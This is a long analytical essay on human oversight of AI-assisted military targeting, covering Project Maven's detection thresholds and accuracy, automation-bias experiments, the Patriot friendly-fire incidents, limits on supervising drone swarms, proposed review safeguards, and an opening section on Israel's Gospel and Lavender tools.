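A day's footage might contain 10,000 objects, of which 50 are launchers. At a loose setting, the software flags 90 per cent of the launchers (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else (its *false-alarm rate*). Because 2 per cent of the 9,950 other objects is 199, the analyst gets 244 alerts, of which only 45 are right. A stricter setting, with 70 per cent sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, gives about 55 alerts, of which 35 are right, but it misses 15 launchers instead of 5.

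| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 199 | about 20 |
| Total alerts | 244 | about 55 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 18% | 64% |

At 20 seconds per alert, one analyst needs 81 minutes to review the alerts from the loose setting and about 18 minutes for those from the strict one. The strict setting also flags roughly 180 fewer non-launcher vehicles as possible targets, but it misses ten more launchers, which may later fire at someone.

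The better setting depends on what happens after an alert. The loose setting makes sense if a second drone will take a closer look at everything flagged, because a false alarm then wastes only some flying time. If the alerts go to a hurried analyst and then to an artillery battery, a false alarm may get a farmer killed. Whoever sets the threshold makes this judgment about risk to soldiers and civilians before any operator looks at the screen. That could be Palantir, a Pentagon office or the unit itself, and public accounts of Maven don't establish which. Under any account of meaningful human control that requires adequate information, the analyst should at least know the setting.

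The same detector's alerts are also much less reliable where there are fewer launchers to find. In a quiet district with 5 launchers among 10,000 objects, the loose setting still raises about 200 false alarms but finds only four or five launchers, so about one alert in 45 is right. An analyst who learned to trust the detector's boxes at the front would be badly wrong to trust them as much in the quiet district.

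This is also why a single accuracy figure means little. A detector that never raised an alert would be right about 9,950 of the 10,000 objects, so it would be 99.5 per cent accurate but useless. The loose setting scores lower, at 98 per cent.

### Following the vehicle and adding other sensors

An artillery crew can't use a box from a single frame if the launcher then drives off. Tracking software therefore links the boxes from one frame to the next by comparing their position, speed and appearance, so that the analyst sees one box moving with one vehicle. Tracking is harder when the vehicle disappears from view. If the launcher drives under the orchard's trees and a farm truck comes out on the other side, the tracker may attach the launcher's box to the truck. An analyst who has watched the whole sequence can notice this, but one who opens the track a minute later sees a truck that the software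 has already labelled a launcher.

Other software works out the vehicle's location. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that in the early combat trials the Maven team used Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates an object's coordinates and shows them on a map.

The vehicle then appears on the map alongside data from other sources. Manson counted 179 data sources feeding the version that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used in 2024. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) lists mobile-phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors among the data Maven draws on. The analyst can click from the drone's picture of the launcher to a radar image of the same spot without leaving the map. Cukor said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting such data and 3 per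 cent analysing it. That figure is surely rough, but it explains why officers like the system.

A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a radar checks all 244 alerts from the loose setting, with the same error rates as the video software, and its errors are independent of the software's. It confirms 40 or 41 of the 45 real launchers and only about 4 of the 199 false alarms, so about nine in ten of the remaining alerts are correct.

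Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they are prone to the same mistakes. A water tanker that resembles a launcher on video may also resemble one on radar, in which case the radar match adds little. Phone data showing that a suspected fighter is nearby could be just as misleading if somebody put him on the list because an earlier detection placed him near a launcher. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes this point in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describing a series of flawed algorithms that "build off of each other". If four such steps are each right nine times out of ten, and their errors are independent, all four are right only about two times in three.

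The Pentagon's AI chief says the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This saves analysts a lot of copying between systems, but it may also leave them with fewer separate screens to compare for discrepancies.

### From nomination to strike

A *target nomination* is a proposal that an object or person be considered for attack, made before anyone approves a strike. Accounts differ on whether the user or the software makes the proposal. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a vehicle that the software has detected and puts it forward as a possible target. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says the software nominates up to 1,000 targets an hour to its users.

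*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes 1,000 an hour as a goal that army leaders hoped to reach. The figure refers to good decisions by firing units, including decisions to dismiss a target, so it would measure how fast people decide rather than how fast software nominates targets. The study draws on interviews with the 18th Airborne Corps and a visit to one of its exercises, so its version comes from closer to the source. The exercise material it describes doesn't show that anyone had reached the goal.

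Anyone reviewing a nomination should check more than the label. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers practised identifying and locating possible targets, then filtering them "down to the lawful valid targets", ranking them and assigning them to units that could fire. For the launcher, someone has to ask whether it still works, who is in the orchard and whether the army wants to use a missile on it. The yellow box shows none of this, though some of it may be on the map.

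The evidence on how much of this questioning happens in practice is testimony. Manson quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." One officer's recollection doesn't establish a general habit or show what checks came before or after.

Software can detect a vehicle correctly without an attack on it being justified, as a 2019 raid in Syria shows. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Manson's book, describes what happened near the village of Barisha while American special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor,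 a man named Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

There was a vehicle, so the software may have done what its makers intended. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was about who was inside. What else the commander knew isn't public. But when software finds something that people had overlooked, they may have no earlier observations of it to check the alert against.

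If the launcher passes review, a recommendation algorithm described by CSIS lists and ranks the aircraft or artillery that could hit it. The user compares them by how soon they could strike, their distance and their fuel. According to Sandboxx, the tool also accounts for the weapons an aircraft is carrying and the location of friendly troops. A person picks from the list, but the software sets the order, and any option it leaves out is easy to forget.

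Officials are most emphatic about human control at the approval stage. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target. Probasco's account supports the formal part of this claim, since the system passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval under the army's existing procedures. Neither source establishes what the approving officer looks at, which could be the video itself or a summary line such as "launcher, confirmed" with the analyst's name beside it.

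The order can then travel electronically. Sandboxx reports that Maven sent fire orders to a rocket artillery system in a test in 2020, and that by 2023 it was generating fire missions through the army's artillery software in real operations. No one has to retype the coordinates, which removes a common source of error but also means that one fewer person reads them.

Drones or other sensors film the result of the strike, and the system stores the damage assessment next to the original nomination. Analysts can see from the footage whether the launcher is burning. If somebody looks closely enough at the wreck to tell that it was a water tanker, the record could help developers find out why it was mistaken for a launcher. A list of destroyed "launchers" that nobody has checked would make the software look better than it is.

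According to Probasco, the corps used this process in exercises to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that many regard as the most efficient in American history, with about 20 people instead of the cell's more than 2,000. Much of the reduction in staff must come from clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. But Palantir's Chad Wahlquist told an interviewer that the 2,000 had been intelligence officers who were trying to do targeting "and look at stuff". If he is right, some of the people removed from the process were reviewers.

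### What language models have added

The detectors that draw boxes on video are computer-vision models trained for that task. Large language models, which came later, work on text and on the detections that other software has already produced. They don't seem to find launchers in the video themselves, at least in public accounts.

Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop plans of action. An analyst might ask in plain English where launchers have been parking at night, and get back a list of three orchards and a suggestion to watch the road between them.

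CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that confirm some of the tools. One lets users ask questions about documents they upload, another gives assistants access to a unit's own data, and a third lets people build functions without writing code. Palantir's 2023 demonstration, which illustrated what the company planned, also showed an assistant proposing courses of action. In March 2026 Palantir described an example in which such an assistant received drone detections and recommended next steps. Anthropic's model Claude ran these functions when CSIS described them, though Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute over its use. Terrill cites officials who say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day.

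The official who credited language models with a fivefold increase in targets did not break down where the gain came from. If the models sped up paperwork, they would affect human control much less than if they suggested whom to attack. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding as the process gets faster, though this is her judgment from interviews, not a measurement.

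A yellow box is also easier for an analyst to check than a written summary. The box sits on top of the evidence, so the analyst can look at the pixels inside it and disagree. A sentence stating that launchers use three orchards may be based on 400 detections across two weeks of video, and the analyst would have to open many of them to check it. If the loose threshold produced those detections, most could be wrong, and the analyst couldn't tell from how fluently the sentence was written.

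### How accurate are the detections?

There is little public information about Maven's accuracy, and most of it is old. A week into the first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited by Trajectory Magazine. But Kraus, drawing on Manson, says more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in the early period.

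Both figures could be true. The 80 per cent could be the share of real objects that the software found, and the other figure the share of its alerts that were wrong. The detector would then resemble the loose setting above, which finds 90 per cent of launchers while 82 per cent of its alerts are false. The figures may also come from different months or places. Neither is strong evidence of how the software in use today performs.

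In the best-known comparison with people, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. This is a good reason to keep analysts in the process, but adding them won't necessarily raise accuracy to 84 per cent. If the 60 per cent means that the software missed four objects in ten, an analyst who looks only at the boxes it drew will miss them too.

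Maven's accuracy depends heavily on terrain. Bloomberg reported that its training data emphasised deserts and that it did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people were walking in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A unit that moves to another country would need new footage, labels and tests before it could rely on the boxes as much as it used to.

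Weather has a similar effect. Soldiers told Probasco that they noticed an algorithm getting worse as conditions changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. This is the best evidence that people using Maven have exercised control over it, and they did more than click on individual boxes. That control depended on soldiers who knew the software well and had company engineers beside them during exercises, so a reservist who has just received an account is less able to exercise it.

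No comparable accuracy measurements from 2025 or 2026 appear to be public. The programme probably has some, since Probasco reports that it hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously. CSIS says that by all accounts the system's performance has improved dramatically, but the figures it gives are for speed and the number of targets. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2017, so Maven's detectors very likely have too. It is unknown how much better they are in a jungle, or against an enemy who hides launchers under tarpaulins. Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found in March 2026 that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. They add that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

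Supporters of Maven expect better detection to save lives. One team member argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Maven had no part in that strike, so this is a guess. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after it was introduced in December 2017. That doesn't show the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes it assisted is classified and other things about the campaign may have changed. A more accurate detector could make each strike safer and still lead to more civilian deaths if commanders use it to carry out many more strikes.

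### Ukraine's Delta and NATO's Maven

Ukraine's main system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It grew as units asked for more, and it now includes live drone video with AI analysis, identification of friendly forces and secure messaging. According to CSIS, it takes in data from drones, satellites, microphones that detect aircraft, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

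Ukraine's detection steps are much the same as Maven's. Its Ministry of Defence writes in *What is the kill chain* that automatic recognition speeds up finding a target, continuous video analysis helps with tracking, and other algorithms help to choose the means of attack. The ministry says AI shortens each stage without replacing any of them. Its main measure of effectiveness is the time from detection to engagement, which does not show how often the detection was right.

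The larger difference is that the Maven Smart System's map, as CSIS describes it, shows intelligence and targets, while Delta's also helps units plan missions and keep their drones out of one another's way. A drone strike in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. They may be watching live video of the launcher from a drone they control, so they can fly closer or wait for the launcher to leave the orchard. An American officer approving a strike from a distant headquarters may have many more sources of data but less chance to take another look. But Ukrainian crews work under jamming and enemy fire, and Ukraine hasn't published error rates that would show whether being closer leads to fewer mistakes.

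NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of Maven from Palantir on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. *ИИ Maven достиг полной операционной готовности в составе сил НАТО*, a 2026 report from the Russian aggregator VPK.name, cites alliance sources as saying that the system is now fully operational, but this needs confirmation from NATO.

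Probasco notes that the Maven Smart System can restrict what each user sees according to role and security clearance, which helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. These restrictions matter more in an alliance than in a single army, and without them governments would share much less. But they could also mean that an allied officer sees a yellow box around the launcher and a note that another source confirms it, without permission to see what that source is. The officer could still refuse to approve the strike, but could not check whether the confirmation is independent of the video.

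## How well people supervise automated tools and groups of drones

An analyst who reviews alerts from drone video can accept a wrong label or reject a right one. Requiring a human in the loop does not prevent either mistake because, as DiNapoli points out, the requirement sets no standard for how well that person must do the job. Psychologists and engineers have measured how well people check automated output, mostly in settings much simpler than war. Limits on attention affect both this work and the supervision of many drones by one person.

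### Too much trust and too little

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, such as when an analyst approves a yellow box that the software wrongly drew around a water tanker. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, an analyst might never look at the orchard where a launcher is parked because no box appeared there.

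The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Distrusting the software can therefore be dangerous, for example when it correctly marks a building as a school and an analyst ignores it.

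More accurate software can make over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has just seen 500 correct labels has little reason to check the next one carefully.

A more accurate detector may reduce the number of mistakes that get through even if the analyst checks its work less carefully. Suppose a detector gets 100 labels in 1,000 wrong and a wary analyst catches 80 of them, so 20 mistakes get through. A better detector gets only 10 wrong, and an analyst who has stopped looking closely catches 2, so 8 get through. But the analyst now contributes almost nothing, and probably won't notice if the detector starts failing in a new country.

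### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

Participants began with five practice rounds, with immediate feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. After each answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

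Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right about half the time, so it must have contradicted about half of the first answers. Assuming that hardly anyone changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, participants changed nearly half of the answers it contradicted.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. The estimated chance was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. People who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who had got no practice aircraft right did so over 25 per cent of the time, compared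 with 18 per cent for those who had got every one right.

Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, but the main results count these switches together with those from right to wrong, so they don't measure automation bias alone. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when tossing a coin would have got 2.5, so many of them had no good reason to prefer their own judgment. They were members of the public with nothing at stake, and Horowitz and Kahn suggest repeating the study with people who do the job.

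The experiment also differs from drone-video analysis in that participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst using the Maven Smart System sees the box and its label straight away. People tend to stick to an answer they have already given, so the experiment may understate how much a label influences someone who hasn't formed a view yet.

### West Point cadets do better

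In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the rounds counted, and the young civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures are low partly because the total includes rounds in which the AI was right. In an analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The cadets' rate was less than half the civilians', but they still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, even though the pictures showed enough of the aircraft for them to find the right answer themselves.

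Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. Among the young civilians, the amount of testing had almost no effect.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five of the easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, which makes about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. Their total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed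 would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

The researchers attribute the cadets' better performance to military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, identifying 77 per cent of practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the comparison group. The analysis adjusts for this difference but can't adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots gave many people first-hand experience of AI's mistakes. The cadets took a 12-minute survey and earned a little course credit whether or not their answers were right. The survey didn't test them at the end of a night shift or measure errors of omission.

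### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, and the Navy pilot, Nathan White. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the system had identified the planes as enemy missiles. In a third incident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a Patriot battery south of Najaf was preparing to fire at an American F-16 when the F-16's pilot disabled the battery with a radar-homing missile.

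The Patriot crews could watch for long stretches and then have to make a decision in seconds. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare them to air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators. The crews had to track air traffic they couldn't direct and be ready to respond quickly and precisely. The slides add that the simulators did not train crews for false targets, which sometimes appeared on the real displays. If so, crews had practised shooting at targets on the display without practising how to judge whether those targets were real.

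The inquiries into the shootdowns found causes beyond automation bias. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force board blamed the loss of the Tornado on a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast the signal that identifies a friendly aircraft. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* adds that the crew apparently lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake. Even a crew that questioned the Patriot's classification would therefore have had less information to check it against.

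*Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, likewise attributes the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley afterwards led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant. Horowitz and Kahn point to the Army's practice of leaving the system on its automated settings by default. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the Patriot as an example of bias that comes from an organisation's policies and procedures, in contrast to the Navy's Aegis. The source of the bias matters for deciding who was at fault, because an operator who follows an order to trust the machine isn't necessarily showing automation bias if the people who wrote the order decided to trust it.

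### Twenty seconds or five minutes

A drone-video analyst may have more time than a Patriot crew to look at each target, but has many more targets to check. In the earlier example, the loose setting gave one analyst 244 alerts a day, 199 of them false. Reviewing them all takes 81 minutes at 20 seconds each, or just over 20 hours at five minutes each. One analyst can complete at most 96 five-minute reviews in an eight-hour shift, so the work needs three analysts, even without breaks.

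Whether the extra time is worth it depends on how many mistakes it catches. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst never rejects a real launcher, and spots half of the false alarms in 20 seconds and 95 per cent in five minutes. A third option is for the analyst to check every alert for 20 seconds, then spend five minutes on each one they didn't reject.

| Review | Total time | False alarms approved | Share of approvals that are launchers |
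|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each | 1 h 21 min | about 100 | 31% |
| 5 minutes each | 20 h 20 min | about 10 | 82% |
| 20 seconds each, then 5 minutes for the rest | about 13 h 30 min | 5 to 10 | 82–90% |

The two-stage review takes about a third less time than the full review, but it relies heavily on reviewers never dismissing a launcher after a quick look, which is unlikely if the launcher is under a tarpaulin. None of the three options finds the five launchers that the detector missed.

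Alerts also don't arrive evenly. If they did, there would be one about every six minutes, and analysts working in shifts could spend five minutes on each and just keep up. But if 60 arrive in one busy hour, one analyst gets through 12 and leaves 48 waiting. The last of those will wait another four hours, and by then the launcher has probably gone. The pressure to cut reviews to 20 seconds will be greatest in busy hours like this, when more civilians may also be fleeing the fighting.

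### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Researchers use the word *fan-out* for the number of vehicles that one person can supervise at acceptable performance. The usual formula needs two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to deal with it before it can carry on alone:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

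If a drone can fly alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the formula gives 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 drones per operator. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can attend to the other five, then return to the first just as it needs help again.

This only works if every drone asks for help at a convenient moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, therefore added the time that vehicles spend waiting. MIT student slides about the work, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list three kinds of waiting. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what is wrong and fixes it, while the operator is busy with other vehicles, and while the operator hasn't yet responded to a new situation. Waiting time joins interaction time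 below the line:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of two minutes, the example becomes 10 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.5, which in practice means three drones instead of six.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of several identical aircraft doing independent tasks, including the waiting time reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the aircraft ran themselves and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the number was 36 per cent lower than the model without waiting time predicted. For the six drones in the example, a 67 per cent reduction would leave about two, and a 36 per cent reduction just under four.

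The assumption that tasks are independent, which Crandall and Cummings (2007) also make in their work on fan-out, fits combat poorly. If an enemy starts jamming, all six drones may need help at once, and the last one waits ten minutes while the operator deals with the other five. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a 2025 dissertation, finds the older formulas too optimistic for another reason. Measurements of neglect time have mixed how long a robot can manage alone with how its supervisor behaves. A distracted operator who leaves a robot alone for ten minutes makes it look more capable than it is.

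Measured fan-out can be much lower than six. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the basic formula, each robot that could plan took up about 43 per cent of a person's time, and each robot that couldn't took up about 60 per cent.

When drones search for targets, the time it takes to review their alerts, rather than the work of flying them, may limit how many one person can supervise. If each drone flies itself perfectly but raises an alert every ten minutes, and the operator takes five minutes to review each alert, the basic formula gives three drones. At 20 seconds per alert, it gives 31. An armed force can therefore claim a tenfold increase in the number of drones one person supervises by accepting a quicker look at each target, without improving the drones. A fan-out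 figure means little unless "acceptable performance" includes the quality of those reviews.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise far more than six vehicles comes from OFFSET, a programme in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes. They measured the workload of their team's two swarm commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

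A commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town and the robots in it. The commander gave orders to groups of robots, such as to survey the outside of a building, and software could choose which robots to send. The robots planned their own routes and could swap places when a battery ran low. Much of the mission followed a plan the team had prepared and simulated beforehand.

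The result fits the fan-out formula if the commander supervises groups rather than individual robots. Suppose 100 robots work in five groups, and each group needs two minutes of attention after ten minutes alone. Under the formula, one commander can supervise up to six such groups, so five are manageable. However, a robot that behaves oddly inside a group of 20 may get no attention.

An algorithm used data from sensors on the commanders to estimate their overall workload, and classed them as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates. Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that overload was frequent but lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", and that the commanders still completed their missions. That seems acceptable for a survey of empty buildings, but a few minutes is a long time if somebody has to call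 off an attack.

The trials also provide little evidence about commanders' judgment. Printed square codes represented civilians, enemies and explosives, and DARPA chose them because the robots' cameras could read them easily. A robot that read a code looked up its meaning in a table, so the commanders never had to decide whether a blurred figure was a fighter or a farmer, which is the hard part of the analyst's job. The robots also needed a clear line to the base station and periodically lost contact.

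"One person" refers only to the commander, who worked with a larger crew. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by another OFFSET team, lists five roles. That team's commander followed the situation without directly commanding the swarm, an operator turned the plan into orders, a "health engineer" monitored the network and individual robots, and field officers and support staff handled the remaining work. Two commanders are also a very small sample, and both had trained on the system.

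*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how people cope when the number of drones changes, as it will when some crash or run out of power. In the study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewer had to say what colour it had been. Adding or removing a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, people were less accurate than when it had stayed the same size from one clip to the next. After small reductions, people tended to report a higher workload than the new number of drones would explain, as if the earlier effort had not worn off.

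The participants were online volunteers watching coloured dots, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring. They think operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling unexpected problems. They are probably right, but this makes the results hard to apply to an armed swarm, where an unexpected problem might be a bus arriving next to the target.

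Supervisors do sometimes catch the software's mistakes. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that entered DARPA's underground robot competition with a design that left the human supervisor little to do. At the first event, in a tunnel, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes misreported an object's type or location. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, and the team had to improve the interface to reduce it.

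### What might make supervision better

The cadet experiment is the most direct evidence that training helps, although the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. In the nine-country experiment, people with some AI background followed AI advice more often than those with none, so a short course might lead officers to trust the software without knowing where it fails. Training on false targets, which the Patriot simulators left out, seems more promising than general lessons about AI.

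*Showing the software's uncertainty* worked for the cadets, who relied less on an adviser that was still in testing, but had little effect on the young civilians. Much depends on what the screen shows. A score of 0.87 beside a box encourages trust. On the loose setting, a note that four in five alerts in this district are false would be more useful to the analyst. Explanations are a less reliable remedy because simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, according to Kahn and colleagues. They find more support for designs that make people check the output independently.

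The aircraft experiments suggest asking for the person's answer before showing the machine's. Software could outline a vehicle without naming it, and reveal the label "launcher" only after the analyst has typed what it looks like. This would at least record how often the analyst and the software disagree. It takes longer, though, and neither experiment compared it with showing the advice first.

Neither experiment tested a *forced delay* either. In the nine-country experiment, people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with a more obscured picture, so the difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone. A compulsory minute per alert would lengthen the 81-minute review to just over four hours. The delay may help analysts who have a radar image to compare, but those who have only the box may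 just wait for it to end.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, proposes a second reviewer for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves one false alarm in five. Out of 199 false alarms, a single reviewer lets through about 40, and two who judge independently let through about 8. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, about 40 still get through. The second reviewer therefore shouldn't see the first one's answer.

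The same article proposes a spoken check, in which the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model used and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each in turn. It also suggests marking recommendations that rely on training data of doubtful origin. These are an officer's suggestions for units to try, and the article gives no test results. A commander could still acknowledge all four items mechanically, especially in the article's scenario, which allows 90 seconds for the whole decision, including 30 for the lawyer.

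*Planted errors* test whether supervision is working. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners watch. A unit could add 12 wrongly labelled vehicles to each day's 244 alerts, which would take an hour to review at five minutes each. If an analyst catches all of the first 30, the true rate of missed errors could still be nearly 10 per cent, so it takes a few weeks to be confident that someone is catching almost everything. Testers could also remove the software's box around a known launcher and see whether anyone notices, which would cover the errors of omission that the aircraft experiments left out. They would have to make sure that no planted target reached a unit that could fire at it.

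If each review takes five minutes, the limit on alerts per analyst can be no higher than 96 in an eight-hour shift. The unit can pass any further alerts to another analyst, if it has one, or raise the detector's threshold and accept that it will miss more launchers. It can also leave the extra alerts unreviewed, provided that nobody may attack based on them. Without one of these arrangements, analysts will probably shorten their reviews to fit every alert into the shift.

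## Human review of AI-nominated targets in Gaza and Iran

In Israel's war in Gaza and the American war with Iran, people have had to approve thousands of targets that software helped find, rank or describe. Both armed forces say that people made the decisions. In Gaza, one intelligence source said, a reviewer could spend about 20 seconds on each person marked for attack. In Iran, several groups of specialists apparently approved a strike on a school because they all trusted the same outdated record.

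### The Gospel and Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting tools comes from two investigations by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The first, in late 2023, described Habsora, or "the Gospel", which marks buildings as targets. The Conversation repeats the investigation's claim that the tool generated targets "almost automatically", and cites a former intelligence officer's description of it as "a mass assassination factory". Common Dreams reports that it marks dozens of buildings and other structures a day.

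The second investigation, in April 2024, was about Lavender, which marks people. Yuval Abraham, who wrote it, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets for assassination. According to UPI (2024), the Guardian reported that Israel had used the Lavender database to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly monitored the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families.

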